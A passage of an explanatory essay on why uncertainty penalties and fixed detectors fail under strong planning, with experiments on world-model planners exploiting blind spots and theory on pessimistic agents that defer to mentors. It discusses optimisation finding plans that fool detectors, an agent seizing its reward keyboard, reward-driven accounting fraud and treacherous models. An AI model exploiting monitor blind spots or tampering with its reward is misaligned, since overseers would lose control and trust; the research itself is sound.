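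His second result, which is closer to that case, concerns linear models with more parameters than data points, trained by gradient descent from random starting weights. Training never changes the combinations of weights that the data do not constrain, so these keep their starting values. The variance of the ensemble's predictions is therefore proportional to the square of the scale of the starting weights, which engineers choose. Doubling the scale quadruples the apparent uncertainty, even with the same data. Ensembles of 256 models matched his formula with a typical error of 1.9 per cent.

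This second problem is less serious for a penalty because, in the linear case, the spread is still larger for inputs that the data constrain less. Only its overall size is wrong. A suitable λ would correct that, but the designers couldn't find it by trial and error for plans that nobody can check.

### Ways to expose shared errors

Using more varied models in the ensemble helps. Eisenstein and colleagues got better results when pretraining varied, and Chen found that among ensembles of equally good models, those with less correlated errors did better. But choosing models from different families may not make their errors much more independent. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel went from being equivalent to 2.2 independent judges to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

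Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false statements that both accepted only fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another way of reading the models' verdicts it didn't fall at all. Their formula explains why the gain is small. If two models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then both accept a false statement at the rate

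p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20 per cent of false statements and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept the same false statement 9.8 per cent of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent, but halving both error rates while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2 per cent. Making models more accurate may therefore reduce shared errors more than making them less alike.

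A worst-case rule can block an error if even one member of the ensemble dissents. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and those that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. Their majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5. However, at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Acting only on unanimous answers would therefore have avoided nearly all the errors, but it would also have blocked the correct answer on every question that any of the 15 models got wrong.

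Outside measurements supply information that the scores lack, but they bring errors of their own. If a designer checks an ensemble against one imperfect measure of quality, the measure's noise looks exactly like an error shared by every judge. Afrin and Shihab show how a second measure can remove this noise. Subtracting each measure from the judges' scores gives two noisy versions of the judges' errors. If the noise in one measure is unrelated to the noise in the other and to the judges' errors, the covariance between the two versions recovers the true covariance of the judges' errors.

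This worked in simulation. On real maths problems, where one measure was an exact check of the answer, a test with 80 problems gave a limit too loose to be useful. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs of answers. Two learned measures of quality agreed moderately on the maths problems (a rank correlation of 0.42) but tended to disagree on open-ended prompts (−0.21). Outside measurement is therefore hardest for open-ended goals, which would need it most. If people can't check a plan, they may have no independent measurement of it until they carry it out.

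A wider class of hypotheses could help without any new measurement. The five judges that scored the long answer higher all learned the same explanation of their data, but an ensemble could also include a model in which the raters merely favoured length. The two explanations would give the long answer different scores, and a worst-case rule would use the lower one. Young similarly argues that if half the members assumed the hidden coin was heads and half assumed tails, their disagreement would match the true uncertainty.

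Training with different random seeds won't reliably produce such members, so the designers would have to build the alternatives in. They can do this only for possibilities they have thought of, unless the class is broad enough to include the others too. The broadest classes in the theoretical literature include every world that a computer program could simulate. But a wider class also includes more hypotheses that fit all the data and predict disaster for a good plan. In the café example, a worst-case planner with a wide enough class might reject selling purchase histories because of a possible fine, but also reject a new kind of sandwich because of a possible boycott.

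## How search finds plans that the uncertainty estimate accepts

An error shared by the models does no harm until the planner picks a plan that depends on it. A planner that picked plans at random would rarely do so. Search makes picking such a plan far more likely because it looks for high penalised scores, and any plan with a high predicted value and little disagreement between the models gets one, even if the prediction is wrong.

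Let V(p) be the true value of plan p, e(p) the amount by which the model overrates it, and u(p) its total measured uncertainty. The penalised score is then

V(p) + [e(p) − λ · u(p)]

If u meets the condition in Yu and colleagues' guarantee, the part in brackets is never positive, so the planner gains nothing from the model's mistakes. If the penalty is smaller than the error, a larger error can raise the score as much as a better plan can. The planner can't tell the two apart because it uses only the total score. It can therefore find bad plans that look familiar without intending to deceive anyone.

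A penalty can even turn a good choice into a bad one. Suppose the chain of cafés considers opening in the evening, and the models' average prediction, a gain of 10, is correct. The records contain no evening sales, so the models disagree, and u is 3. For doubling the staff, they predict a gain of 8 with u at only 0.2, but they share an error and the plan would lose 5. Without a penalty, the planner chooses evening opening, which scores 10 against 8. With λ at 2, it chooses doubling the staff, which scores 7.6 against 4, because the penalty greatly lowers the score of the unfamiliar plan but barely changes the score of the plan that the models all misjudge.

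### Selection, optimisation and training

A *blind spot* is a set of plans whose value the model badly overestimates and whose measured uncertainty is low. An agent can come to choose a plan from a blind spot by selecting among many candidates, by directly optimising the penalised score, or through training.

Selection, as in best-of-n sampling, uses the score only to choose among candidates generated without it. Overrating grows slowly with the number of candidates, and selection can easily miss a rare blind spot. If one plan in a million lies in a blind spot, 9,000 random candidates have less than a 1 per cent chance of including one.

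Direct optimisation uses the scores to decide where to look next. In each round, the cross-entropy method keeps the best tenth of its candidates and samples new ones near them. In the ideal case, six rounds narrow the search to a millionth of the original range of plans, so 1,800 candidates could reach a blind spot that 9,000 random ones would almost certainly miss. This works only if scores rise as the candidates get closer to the blind spot. Gradient-based planners are even more efficient, because they calculate which small change to each action would improve the score fastest.

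Training puts the same pressure on a policy when developers use the penalised score as the reward, because each update strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. A policy can earn this reward by keeping to situations that the models predict correctly, or by reaching situations where they all make the same error. If it learns to do the second, it can later do so without any search. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a related effect in a language model, where penalising openly discussed shortcuts made unmentioned ones more common.

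Developers can avoid training a policy to satisfy the uncertainty estimate by leaving the estimate out of the reward and using it only to test the finished policy. But if they discard every version that fails and retrain until one passes, they are still selecting for policies that satisfy the estimate. This pressure is weaker than training on the estimate directly, but it grows with the number of attempts.

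### Planning as an attack on the world model

*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) described planning as an adversarial attack by an agent on its own model. Such an attack produces an *adversarial example*, an input optimised until a neural network gives a confident wrong answer, such as a pattern of coloured blocks that an image classifier labels as a cat. The paper added that a more efficient optimiser is more likely to find a plan that fools the model.

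In their first demonstration, researchers used a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They trained a model on about half a million steps of normal operation, then let a gradient-based planner make 10,000 updates to a 30-hour plan for raising production by 30 per cent. The plan moved the valves abruptly, and the reactor strayed far from the model's prediction, exceeding its pressure limit.

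Boney and colleagues addressed this by penalizing unfamiliar plans. They trained a *denoising autoencoder*, a network that learns to remove artificial noise from recorded states and actions. It should change unfamiliar sequences much more than familiar ones, so the planner subtracts the size of the change from the plan's score. With this penalty, the reactor reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than under its human-designed controller. On the simulated half-cheetah, gradient-based planning failed completely without the penalty but achieved an average return of 12,796 with it. The cross-entropy method averaged 10,955 without a penalty.

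The paper also raises an obvious objection, that planning would go on to exploit the weaknesses of the penalty network. Boney and colleagues answer that their network escapes this because it learns the slope of the data's log-probability instead of the probability itself. For an ideal denoiser g,

g(x) − x = σ² · ∇ log p(x)

where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and p is the probability density of the noisy data. This answer is not convincing. The slope is zero at the peaks of the distribution, but also at the bottom of a valley between two peaks. If a robot's records show it stepping equally often with the left foot and with the right, a movement exactly halfway between the two might get no penalty even though it never occurs. Such a blind spot may be too narrow to matter, and the experiments gave no sign that the planner had found one. But a small correction does not prove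 that a plan is familiar.

An experiment in *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of optimisation from that of selection. It used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze and a fixed world model. At each of 300 saved states, the model ranked eight plans, and the robot then executed all eight from that same state. When the plans came from recorded behaviour, the model's ranking had a correlation of 0.41 with the real results, and it picked the best of the eight 27 per cent of the time. When each plan was the winner of a long gradient-based search, the correlation was −0.03 and the model picked the best plan 12 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

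Part of this drop could arise because eight search winners differ less in quality than eight recorded plans, which makes them harder to rank. That would not explain why the model underestimated the search winners' final distance from the goal by 17.4 on average, against 1.9 for the recorded plans. The gap between real and predicted error also widened after the first ten gradient steps of the search. Those steps reduced the real error from 25.3 to 23.0, but after 90 steps it was 23.4, while the predicted error had kept falling.

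### Longer searches with worse results

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measures how often a planner finds a plan that works and then gives it up for one that only looks better. The paper tests three released world models, DINO-WM, JEPA-WM and LeWorldModel (Maes et al.). Each model converts camera images into a *latent state*, a list of numbers that summarises the image, and predicts the latent state after every block of five actions. The goal is also an image, and the planner rates each plan by how close its predicted final latent state is to the goal's latent state.

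The main experiments used the cross-entropy method with the same 30-round settings as in the Push-T example. In two of the tasks, Wall and TwoRoom, the agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. In the third, Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. Wall had 148 problems, and the other two tasks had 200 each. Benchmarks usually let the agent replan, which can hide that a single search failed. Tian and colleagues instead ran one search per problem and executed the current plan in the simulator after every round, always from the same starting point.

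With DINO-WM on Wall, success peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds and fell to 39 per cent after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. After 60 rounds, success was 28 per cent. With LeWorldModel, success fell much less, from 68 to 64 per cent on Cube and from 80 to 77 per cent on TwoRoom.

Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it doesn't. They define a planner's *adversarial rate* as the share of problems on which its final plan fails, counting only problems that it had solved after at least one round of search. The rate ranged from 0 to 68 per cent across thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven combinations had rates of at least 14 per cent, and the other six had rates of 8 per cent or less. Both extremes occurred with the same world model, DINO-WM. Its rate was zero on Push-T and on a maze task, and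 68 per cent on Wall with a planner called MPPI, which averages candidate plans, giving more weight to the better ones.

The failing plans were very hard to detect from the model's predictions. Tian and colleagues tested whether various scores could tell later failures from later successes on problems that the planner had solved at some point. They measured how often a score rated a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random successful one, so 0.5 is chance. Predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example reached 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63.

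The search produces these results because it favours plans whose predicted final state resembles the goal, which is a familiar kind of state. For almost all the failing plans, the predicted ending was as close to the training data as a real camera image would be. A penalty on the novelty of predicted states, like the one in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, therefore has little novelty to penalise after this much search.

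Examining the actions helped only a little. On Wall, many failing plans used larger actions than any in the training data, and a score based on action size reached 0.63. Limiting actions to the range in the training data raised success on Wall from 39 to 52 per cent. On Cube, the failing plans mostly combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. The same limit left the adversarial rate at 16 per cent and slightly lowered success.

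Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a fault in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions change by only one. The model learned both rates and underestimated by half how far an action changes the position, although its error on held-out data looked normal. The planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large.

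An ensemble gave only partial protection. Tian and colleagues retrained four more predictors and penalised disagreement among the five, which raised success on Wall from 39 to 61 per cent. Success probably rose no further because all five had learned from the same faulty positions.

### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues' own remedy compares each plan with the future that the model predicts for it. They train a small network on the recordings to infer the actions that led from one latent state to the next. During planning, they apply it to the predicted states and penalise any difference between the inferred actions and the planned ones. If a plan contains a large push but the model predicts a future that fits only a small one, the network infers a small push and the plan is penalised. They call this the *round-trip check* because it goes from actions to predicted states and back to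 actions.

The network infers only the sum of the five actions in a block. Five moves of one unit and a single move of five units can have the same result, so the states before and after don't show which of them happened. On TwoRoom the network predicted the sum almost perfectly, whereas a network that tried to infer the individual actions did no better than guessing their average. For a plan with H blocks, the mismatch is

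r(p) = (1/H) · Σ ‖g(z_t, z_{t+1}) − s_t‖²

where z_t is the predicted state before block t, s_t is the planned sum of its actions, and g is the network that infers the sum. The planner minimises the predicted cost plus λ · r(p). It resets λ in every round to keep the two terms on a comparable scale.

The check can improve a search even if it can't reliably identify a single bad plan. A detector needs a threshold that separates good plans from bad ones across all problems, and a good plan for a hard problem may have a larger mismatch than a bad plan for an easy one. A search only compares candidates for the same problem. Suppose a good plan has a predicted cost of 3 and a mismatch of 0.5, and a bad plan has a predicted cost of 1 and a mismatch of 1. With λ at 5, their totals are 5.5 and 6, and the good plan wins. In general, it wins when

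λ · [r(bad) − r(good)] > predicted cost(good) − predicted cost(bad)

The check also acts in every round, so a modest preference for consistent plans can keep the search away from a blind spot. On Wall without the check, 85 per cent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs in round 10, but only 44 per cent did in round 20. With the check, 80 per cent carried over in round 20.

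Success on Wall after 30 rounds rose from 39 to 76 per cent, and the adversarial rate fell from 52 to 10 per cent. The check beat every other remedy that left the training data alone:

| Remedy on Wall (DINO-WM, one search per problem) | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Keep actions within the recorded range | 52% |
| Stop after the best round | 56% |
| Penalise disagreement among five predictors | 61% |
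| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Retrain on positions corrected with the simulator | 82% |

On Cube, the check raised success from 64 to 79 per cent. The largest gain was on Wall with JEPA-WM and the MPPI planner, where success rose from 56 to 94 per cent. The check added at most about 3 per cent to planning time in the cases Tian and colleagues timed.

The check brought no significant gain for the six planners that already had low adversarial rates, and JEPA-WM's success on Push-T dropped from 67 to 52 per cent with it. On Wall, replanning also removed much of the need for the check, though a second attempt only helps if the first did nothing irreversible. The released procedure stops each search on Wall after ten rounds, and with that limit the planner solved 88 per cent of the problems by its second plan without the check, against 89 per cent with it.

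Doubling the search to 60 rounds also weakened the check's protection on Wall, where success with the check fell from 76 to 65 per cent, perhaps because the longer search found plans that the check accepted as well. The same change slightly raised success on Cube, so the evidence is mixed. The check tests only whether a plan agrees with the outcome predicted for it. If the café chain planned to double its staff, its models would predict more customers, and a network trained on the same records would infer from those customers that there had been more staff, so the plan would pass.

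### Whether enough search defeats any fixed detector

These results suggest a general argument against relying on an uncertainty estimate, or on any other fixed detector of bad plans. It has four premises:

1. The detector has confident blind spots, where it accepts plans that the model badly overrates.
2. Some plans that the planner can reach fall in them.
3. The penalised score ranks such a plan above every good one.
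4. The detector does not change while the search gets stronger.

If all four premises hold, a strong enough search will choose a bad plan, so anyone who disputes that conclusion has to reject at least one premise. All the experiments above used small planners on simple tasks, with goals that anyone can check in a simulator. They show that this failure can happen, but they can't show how often the premises would hold for a superhuman planner.

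A detector that learns from limited data will almost inevitably have some blind spots, and a more accurate model doesn't necessarily remove them. When Tian and colleagues corrected some internal statistics of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, its error on held-out data fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but the planner's adversarial rate rose slightly, from 7 to 10 per cent.

The best reply to the first premise is to add independent information. If two detectors each miss 1 per cent of bad plans and their misses are unrelated, only one bad plan in 10,000 gets past both. The round-trip check works partly because it uses the planned actions, which novelty scores for predicted states ignore. But a planner that optimises against both detectors will favour bad plans that both miss, and detectors that learn from the same records are likely to miss some of the same plans. Information from outside those records is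 more useful. A lawyer could point out that selling purchase histories might lead to a fine, whatever the sales records show. But someone must understand the plan well enough to know which outside facts matter.

Designers can challenge the second premise by limiting the search. Boney and colleagues found no exploitation in a task where the planner balances a pole on a cart. The planner controls only one force in this task, and the model quickly becomes accurate. Liu and colleagues instead restricted which plans could be chosen. They trained a generator on recorded behaviour to propose plans that lead towards a given goal, used the world model to choose among them, and allowed only five gradient steps of refinement. Across three world models, a robot using this method completed 89 per cent of its mazes. With a planner that used up to 90 steps, it completed 68 per cent and needed about 26 times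 as much computation. In a separate test with one model, success was 84.0 per cent without refinement, 94.7 per cent with two steps and 90.7 per cent with twenty.

Limiting the search clearly helped in that experiment. It is less attractive for a planner meant to find plans people could not devise, because a generator trained on records mostly proposes variations on those records. The designers also have to know when to stop the search. The best stopping point was 11 rounds on Wall and two gradient steps in the maze. The researchers found both by executing plans and counting successes, which can't be done with plans that nobody can check.

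The third premise is weaker for goals that can be completed. Tian and colleagues compared 82 failing plans on Wall and Cube with earlier plans that had worked, and the failing plan always had the lower predicted cost. The planner had already solved these problems and lost the solutions by trying to improve on them. Stopping the search once a plan was predicted to come close enough to the goal might have saved many of the solutions. An open-ended goal has no such stopping point, and if the designers set a target, such as a 5 per cent rise in profits, the goal would no longer be open-ended.

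The last premise fails if the designers keep updating the detector or the model behind it. For example, they can execute the planner's plans, record what happens and retrain the model on the results. Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tried this with DINO-WM and a simulator in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. With a gradient-based planner that could replan, this retraining left the success rate unchanged on Push-T (76 per cent) and Wall (80 per cent), but raised it from 68 to 88 per cent on a maze task. With the cross-entropy method, it raised success on Wall from 82 to 90 per cent.

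A different kind of retraining worked better. Parthasarathy and colleagues made small changes to the recorded states and actions, choosing those that most increased the model's prediction error, and trained the model to still predict the recorded outcome. The gradient-based planner's success rate rose to 92 per cent on Push-T, 96 on Wall and 98 on the maze. They attribute this to the predicted cost varying more smoothly as the actions change, which gives the planner fewer misleading gradients. If they are right, the planner originally failed more because the model's predictions changed erratically between similar plans than because the model lacked data about unusual ones.

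Updating a model can also remove a specific fault once someone has found it. When Tian and colleagues retrained DINO-WM on corrected positions, its adversarial rate on Wall fell from 52 to 5 per cent. They found the fault by executing plans that failed, which did no harm because the plans ran in a simulator.

An agent with an open-ended goal may not be able to get such lessons without causing serious harm, and a strong penalty reduces the new information it collects. Boney and colleagues' agents learned quickly but stopped improving after about ten episodes, at least partly because the penalty discouraged exploration. The planner can also consider millions of plans between updates, and the first plan it finds in a new blind spot of the uncertainty estimate may be irreversible.

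## Agents that assume the worst about anything new

An agent whose first mistake could be irreversible needs protection against events that have never happened before. Two theoretical designs aim to provide it for agents of any strength. Both give the agent an enormous class of world models. For any new event that a simple enough program can recognise, the class includes a model in which that event leads to disaster, even if the designers never thought of the event. Both designs also give the agent a *mentor*, a trusted person or policy that it can hand decisions to. The proofs assume that the agent always finds the best plan by its own standard, so a stronger search can't invalidate them.

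The agent needs a mentor because learning by trial and error is dangerous when mistakes can be irreversible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider agents that are guaranteed to become optimal in the long run in any computable environment. Under an assumption about the true environment, they prove that such an agent is certain to be destroyed or incapacitated eventually. To be sure of finding the best policy, it must eventually try every sequence of actions, including the fatal ones. Both designs therefore leave exploration to the mentor.

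### The worst case among the most probable models

Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe the earlier design in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent gives each world model in its class a weight, the probability that the model is true. After every step it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which shifts weight towards models that predicted the latest observation well. A model's predictions can depend on the whole history, so the class can include worlds that change over time and never return to an earlier state.

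To choose a policy, the agent ranks the models by weight and keeps the most probable ones until together they hold more than a share β of its belief. It then gives each policy the lowest value that any of these models predicts, and follows the policy whose lowest value is highest:

chosen policy = argmax over π of [minimum over ν in M_β of V_ν(π)]

Here M_β is the set of models the agent keeps, and V_ν(π) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in model ν, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

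Suppose the three most probable models have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.08. They predict values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for a bold plan, and 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 for a modest one. With β at 0.85, the agent keeps only the first two models and chooses the bold plan. With β at 0.95, it keeps all three, which lowers the bold plan's worst case to 0.1, so the agent chooses the modest plan.

The agent also has weighted hypotheses about how the mentor behaves. At every step it draws one world model and one of these hypotheses at random, according to their weights, and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world if it behaved that way. The agent calls the mentor if the result exceeds its worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. For example, if the mentor would earn 0.7 and the agent's worst case is 0.5, the gap is 0.2, so the chance of a call is 10 per cent when the random amount is equally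 likely to be anything between 0 and 2. The agent also calls the mentor whenever its best worst-case value is zero, which Cohen and Hutter call the *zero condition*.

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor would, and that the probability of calling the mentor falls to zero. They can't say how long this takes. They illustrate the first result with a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

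### The twin-model argument

The safety theorem concerns events that a program can recognise from the agent's history up to and including its latest action. One example is "the company has just sold its customers' purchase histories". If β is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent never causes such an event for the first time. Either the mentor causes it first or it never happens. The proof has five steps:

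1. Build a twin of the true model. The twin makes the same predictions as the true model until the event happens, and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. If the class contains every model that runs within some limit on computing time, and a program can check for the event quickly enough, then the class also contains the twin. Let c be the twin's starting weight divided by the true model's.
2. Compare the evidence for the two. Until the event happens they make identical predictions, so no observation can favour one over the other, and the ratio of their weights stays at c.
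3. Limit how far the true model's weight can fall. An unlucky run of observations can count against the truth, but the inverse of the true model's weight behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair or worse. A gambler has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever multiplying the stake by 100. So the weight has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its starting value.
4. Check that the agent keeps the twin. The models it leaves out hold less than 1 − β of its belief between them, so it can't leave out a twin that holds more than that.
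5. Look at the agent's options. In the twin, any policy that causes the event with its next action has a value of zero, so its worst-case value is zero too. If another policy has a positive worst case, the agent prefers that one. If no policy does, the zero condition holds and the mentor decides.

If w is the true model's starting weight, the result is

probability that the agent never causes the event first ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c · w)

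Suppose each extra bit of length halves a model's weight, and the twin's program is 20 bits longer than the true model's. Then c is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. If w is 0.5, there is a 99 per cent chance that the true model's weight always stays above 0.005, which keeps the twin's weight above 0.005 · 2⁻²⁰. For the agent to be 99 per cent safe, 1 − β therefore has to be about 5 in a billion, so the agent has to consider models that cover 99.9999995 per cent of its belief.

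The same 99 per cent covers every event whose twin has at least this much weight, because all these twins stay in the set as long as the true model's weight doesn't collapse. At most about a million twins can have this much weight, since all the weights add up to 1 and the true model takes up half. Covering more complex events requires a still smaller 1 − β, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

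One of the models in Cohen and Hutter's agent predicts that the first sale of customer data ends all reward, and no number of ordinary days in the cafés can refute it. The agent therefore doesn't need a model of regulators to avoid selling the cafés' purchase histories.

The agent would treat a new kind of sandwich the same way until the mentor had sold one and rewards had stayed normal. The theorem applies to good and bad events alike.

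### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

Pessimism about the reward itself might prevent the accounting fraud that Yu and colleagues' penalty would allow. Cohen and Hutter imagine an agent whose operators type in its rewards by hand. The reward could depend on how satisfied the operators are or on which keys someone presses, and both models fit all the evidence as long as nobody interferes with the keyboard.

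An agent that maximises expected reward could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which of its two models of the reward is right. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps both models and values the seizure at the lower of their two predictions, which is presumably small because the operators would be unhappy. Similarly, a pessimistic agent rewarded for reported profit could keep a model in which the reward depends on real profit.

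Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal argument and don't regard the matter as settled. Cohen, who summarised the paper in a forum post of the same title (michaelcohen, 2020), guesses that keeping the agent from killing everyone would take far less pessimism than formally guaranteeing that it won't. If he is right, the agent could be useful at a level of β where the theorem guarantees little.

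He also admits that he doesn't know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust. In a reply to the post, Rohin Shah pointed out that an agent with a safe β might always defer to its mentor. The long-run theorem shows that calls to the mentor eventually become rare for any β below 1, but it sets no time limit, so this could take longer than anyone would run the agent.

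### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, replace the worst-case rule with an imagined loss. Their agent maximises ordinary expected reward, averaged over all its world models. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the models also allow for a reward of −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose. The title refers to the agent's position after a long run of good rewards, when it has little left to gain and, according to its models, a great deal to lose from anything new.

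The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the expected value of its best policy is −1 or less. Real rewards are never negative, so the value can fall this low only if the models assign significant probability to the imagined loss. The agent also hands over control at random, less and less often, to learn from what its mentors do.

Its class contains every environment that a computer program can simulate, with shorter programs given more weight. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward and would need unlimited computing power, uses the same class. Ebtekar and Cohen measure how new a moment is by its *stopping complexity*, the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and stops at exactly that moment. A short program can stop at the first sale of customer data. To stop at an unremarkable moment, the shortest program may have to include the step number,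 which takes more bits as the history gets longer.

Under this measure, step one trillion counts as fairly new even if nothing happens then, because its number is easy to describe. If L is large enough, the agent would call a mentor at that step for no good reason, though this would do little harm.

The safety proof builds a disaster model from two programs. The first is any program that has predicted the history correctly, and the second is one that stops at the current moment. A short piece of linking code runs them together and sets the reward to −L forever once the second program stops. The combined program has fitted all the data so far and is only slightly longer than the first, so the agent has to take it seriously. If the second program and the linking code take b bits, the agent gives disaster a probability of at least 2⁻ᵇ. With a probability of disaster p, the value of any policy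 is at most

1 − (L + 1) · p

This is −1 or less when p is at least 2/(L + 1). For b = 20, p is at least one in a million, and an L of about 2.1 million guarantees a handover. For b = 21, L has to be about 4.2 million.

The same calculation applies to an action that would create a new moment, which gives the general result. Let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that can tell whether event E has just happened, and let C be a constant that is the same for all events. If

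L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the agent never causes E before a mentor has. The required L doubles with each bit of the event's complexity. A larger L also demands more precedents. If L is a thousand times the minimum, mentors have to cause the event 36 times before the agent can cause it itself.

### What a larger L costs

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of times the agent's value falls to −1 or less, over its whole life, is at most

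L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w)

where γ is the discount factor and w is the true environment's starting weight. The limit is finite, so these safety handovers eventually become rare, but it grows in proportion to L. With γ at 0.99 and w at 0.5, it is about 69 times L. If L is 2.1 million, that allows about 145 million handovers.

This is an upper limit, and the true number could be much smaller. But the safety result also implies a minimum. At the start of the agent's life every step is new, since a very short program can stop at step 5 or step 50. Applying the result to the trivial event "the agent acts" gives the number of steps at the start on which a mentor has to decide. It depends on how many bits longer the description of the most complex event to be avoided is than that of the trivial one, assuming that the designers set L to the minimum in the formula above:

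| Extra bits in the event's description | Steps left to mentors at the start |
|---|---|
| 10 | 37 |
| 20 | about 6,500 |
| 30 | about 2.4 million |
| 40 | about 1.2 billion |

At one decision per second, 1.2 billion steps take 38 years. Recorded decisions by mentors might supply some of these steps, but the number needed still nearly doubles with each additional bit.

In theory, the performance guarantee is stronger than Cohen and Hutter's, because it includes a rate and covers several mentors. Over the first T steps, the number on which the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), so the share of such steps shrinks towards zero.

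However, the constants are enormous. The guarantee limits the sum of the squared shortfalls, which can't exceed T anyway because values lie between 0 and 1. One term in the limit is 6(L + 1)² · T^(2/3). Even if L is only 1,000, this term alone is larger than T for the first 2 × 10²⁰ steps, so the guarantee adds nothing until then.

The exploration schedule in the proof also reduces the mentors' role slowly. With γ at 0.99, the agent has a 1 per cent chance at each step around step one million of starting a mentor period that lasts about 230 steps, so mentors would still make about 70 per cent of the decisions. Around step one trillion, they would make about 4 per cent. Ebtekar and Cohen expect that experiments will be needed to find out whether any setting of L is both safe and useful for real tasks.

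### Whether the true world has enough weight

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's class of possible worlds includes the true one, which they consider harmless if the class contains every world that a computer program can simulate. One objection is that the agent is part of the world, and a computer can't hold a complete model of a world that includes the computer. Cohen answers this in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum thread about a related design that imitates a person. Cohen's answer is that the agent can model just the world outside its computer, and that this model is as true as one of the whole world as long as the computer's walls don't break.

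The true model's weight is a harder problem. It was 0.5 in the worked example, but a model of the real world could be trillions of bits long and start with a weight close to zero. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the mentor could act alone for a long time first, so that the evidence eliminates most of the wrong models and the true one gains weight.

A commenter in the thread objected that this may not eliminate the most dangerous models. A model could predict everything correctly until a critical moment and then go wrong, for instance because it simulates a reasoner with goals of its own. If the true model takes a trillion bits, the commenter would not be surprised by a *treacherous model* like this that took 100 fewer. Treacherous models would then have about 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the true model, and no evidence from before the critical moment would change that. In Cohen and Hutter's formula,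 w would be about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and 1 − β in the worked example would shrink from 5 in a billion to less than 10⁻³⁸.

Cohen expects the opposite. He thinks a treacherous model should be longer than one that only calculates the truth, because it also has to calculate when to depart from it. The commenter replied that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a much longer one and then run it. The thread doesn't settle the question, and both sides rely on intuitions about programs far too long for anyone to write down.

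Ebtekar and Cohen's safety result avoids this problem. Its condition on L doesn't involve the true world's weight. The proof requires only that the class include all programs, so that a disaster model exists for every history; the true world doesn't have to be in the class. The true world's weight still affects the limit on handovers and the performance guarantee, but only through its logarithm. A model a trillion bits long would multiply the limit on handovers by about 700 billion, which is far less than a factor of 2 to the power of a trillion.

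### Whether the mentor avoids the harm

The theorems allow any event that a mentor causes. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that the system is safe only if the mentor knows what is safe. Cohen replied that the mentor only has to act safely. A café manager who has never thought about privacy law can be a safe mentor because it would never occur to her to sell purchase histories. She doesn't have to recognise the danger in a plan the agent proposes, as she would if her job were to approve or veto plans.

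Cohen also pointed to a result showing that an event which has never happened is useless to a sufficiently pessimistic agent as a way to get reward. The agent therefore wouldn't work towards a disaster even if the mentor were willing to cause one.

But a mentor who acts safely in ordinary circumstances may not do so in circumstances the agent has created. The coin example shows how. Suppose an observer watches the choices and tries to work out whether the coin is fair. If the mentor tossed a fair coin every time, the observer would probably never become 99 per cent sure that it was biased. Cohen and Hutter prove that when the agent makes most of the choices, the observer is certain to become that sure, for any β. Yet when β is high, the choice that brings the observer to 99 per cent is usually made by the mentor, with an ordinary toss of the coin.

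In a company, the agent might take on more and more debt within familiar limits until a routine purchase by the mentor bankrupted it. Cohen and Hutter can rule this out only for actions the mentor has no chance of taking. Ebtekar and Cohen also acknowledge that each mentor inherits the results of others' decisions, and say that researchers need to study how feasible it is for mentors to avoid harm in these conditions.

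### Whether the event is simple enough

The designers don't have to describe the harm themselves, but a short enough description has to exist. A short description can cover many complicated plans. For example, "a person has died because of the agent's action" covers every way of killing someone. The agent avoids a harmful plan if any one short description separates it from everything that has happened before.

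But the description has to work on the agent's own records. If the agent sees the world through cameras, recognising a death might take a one-megabyte program, which is about 8 million bits, so L would have to be at least 2^8,000,000. A program that learned what people look like from the agent's history might be far shorter. Nobody knows how short such descriptions can be for the harms that matter most.

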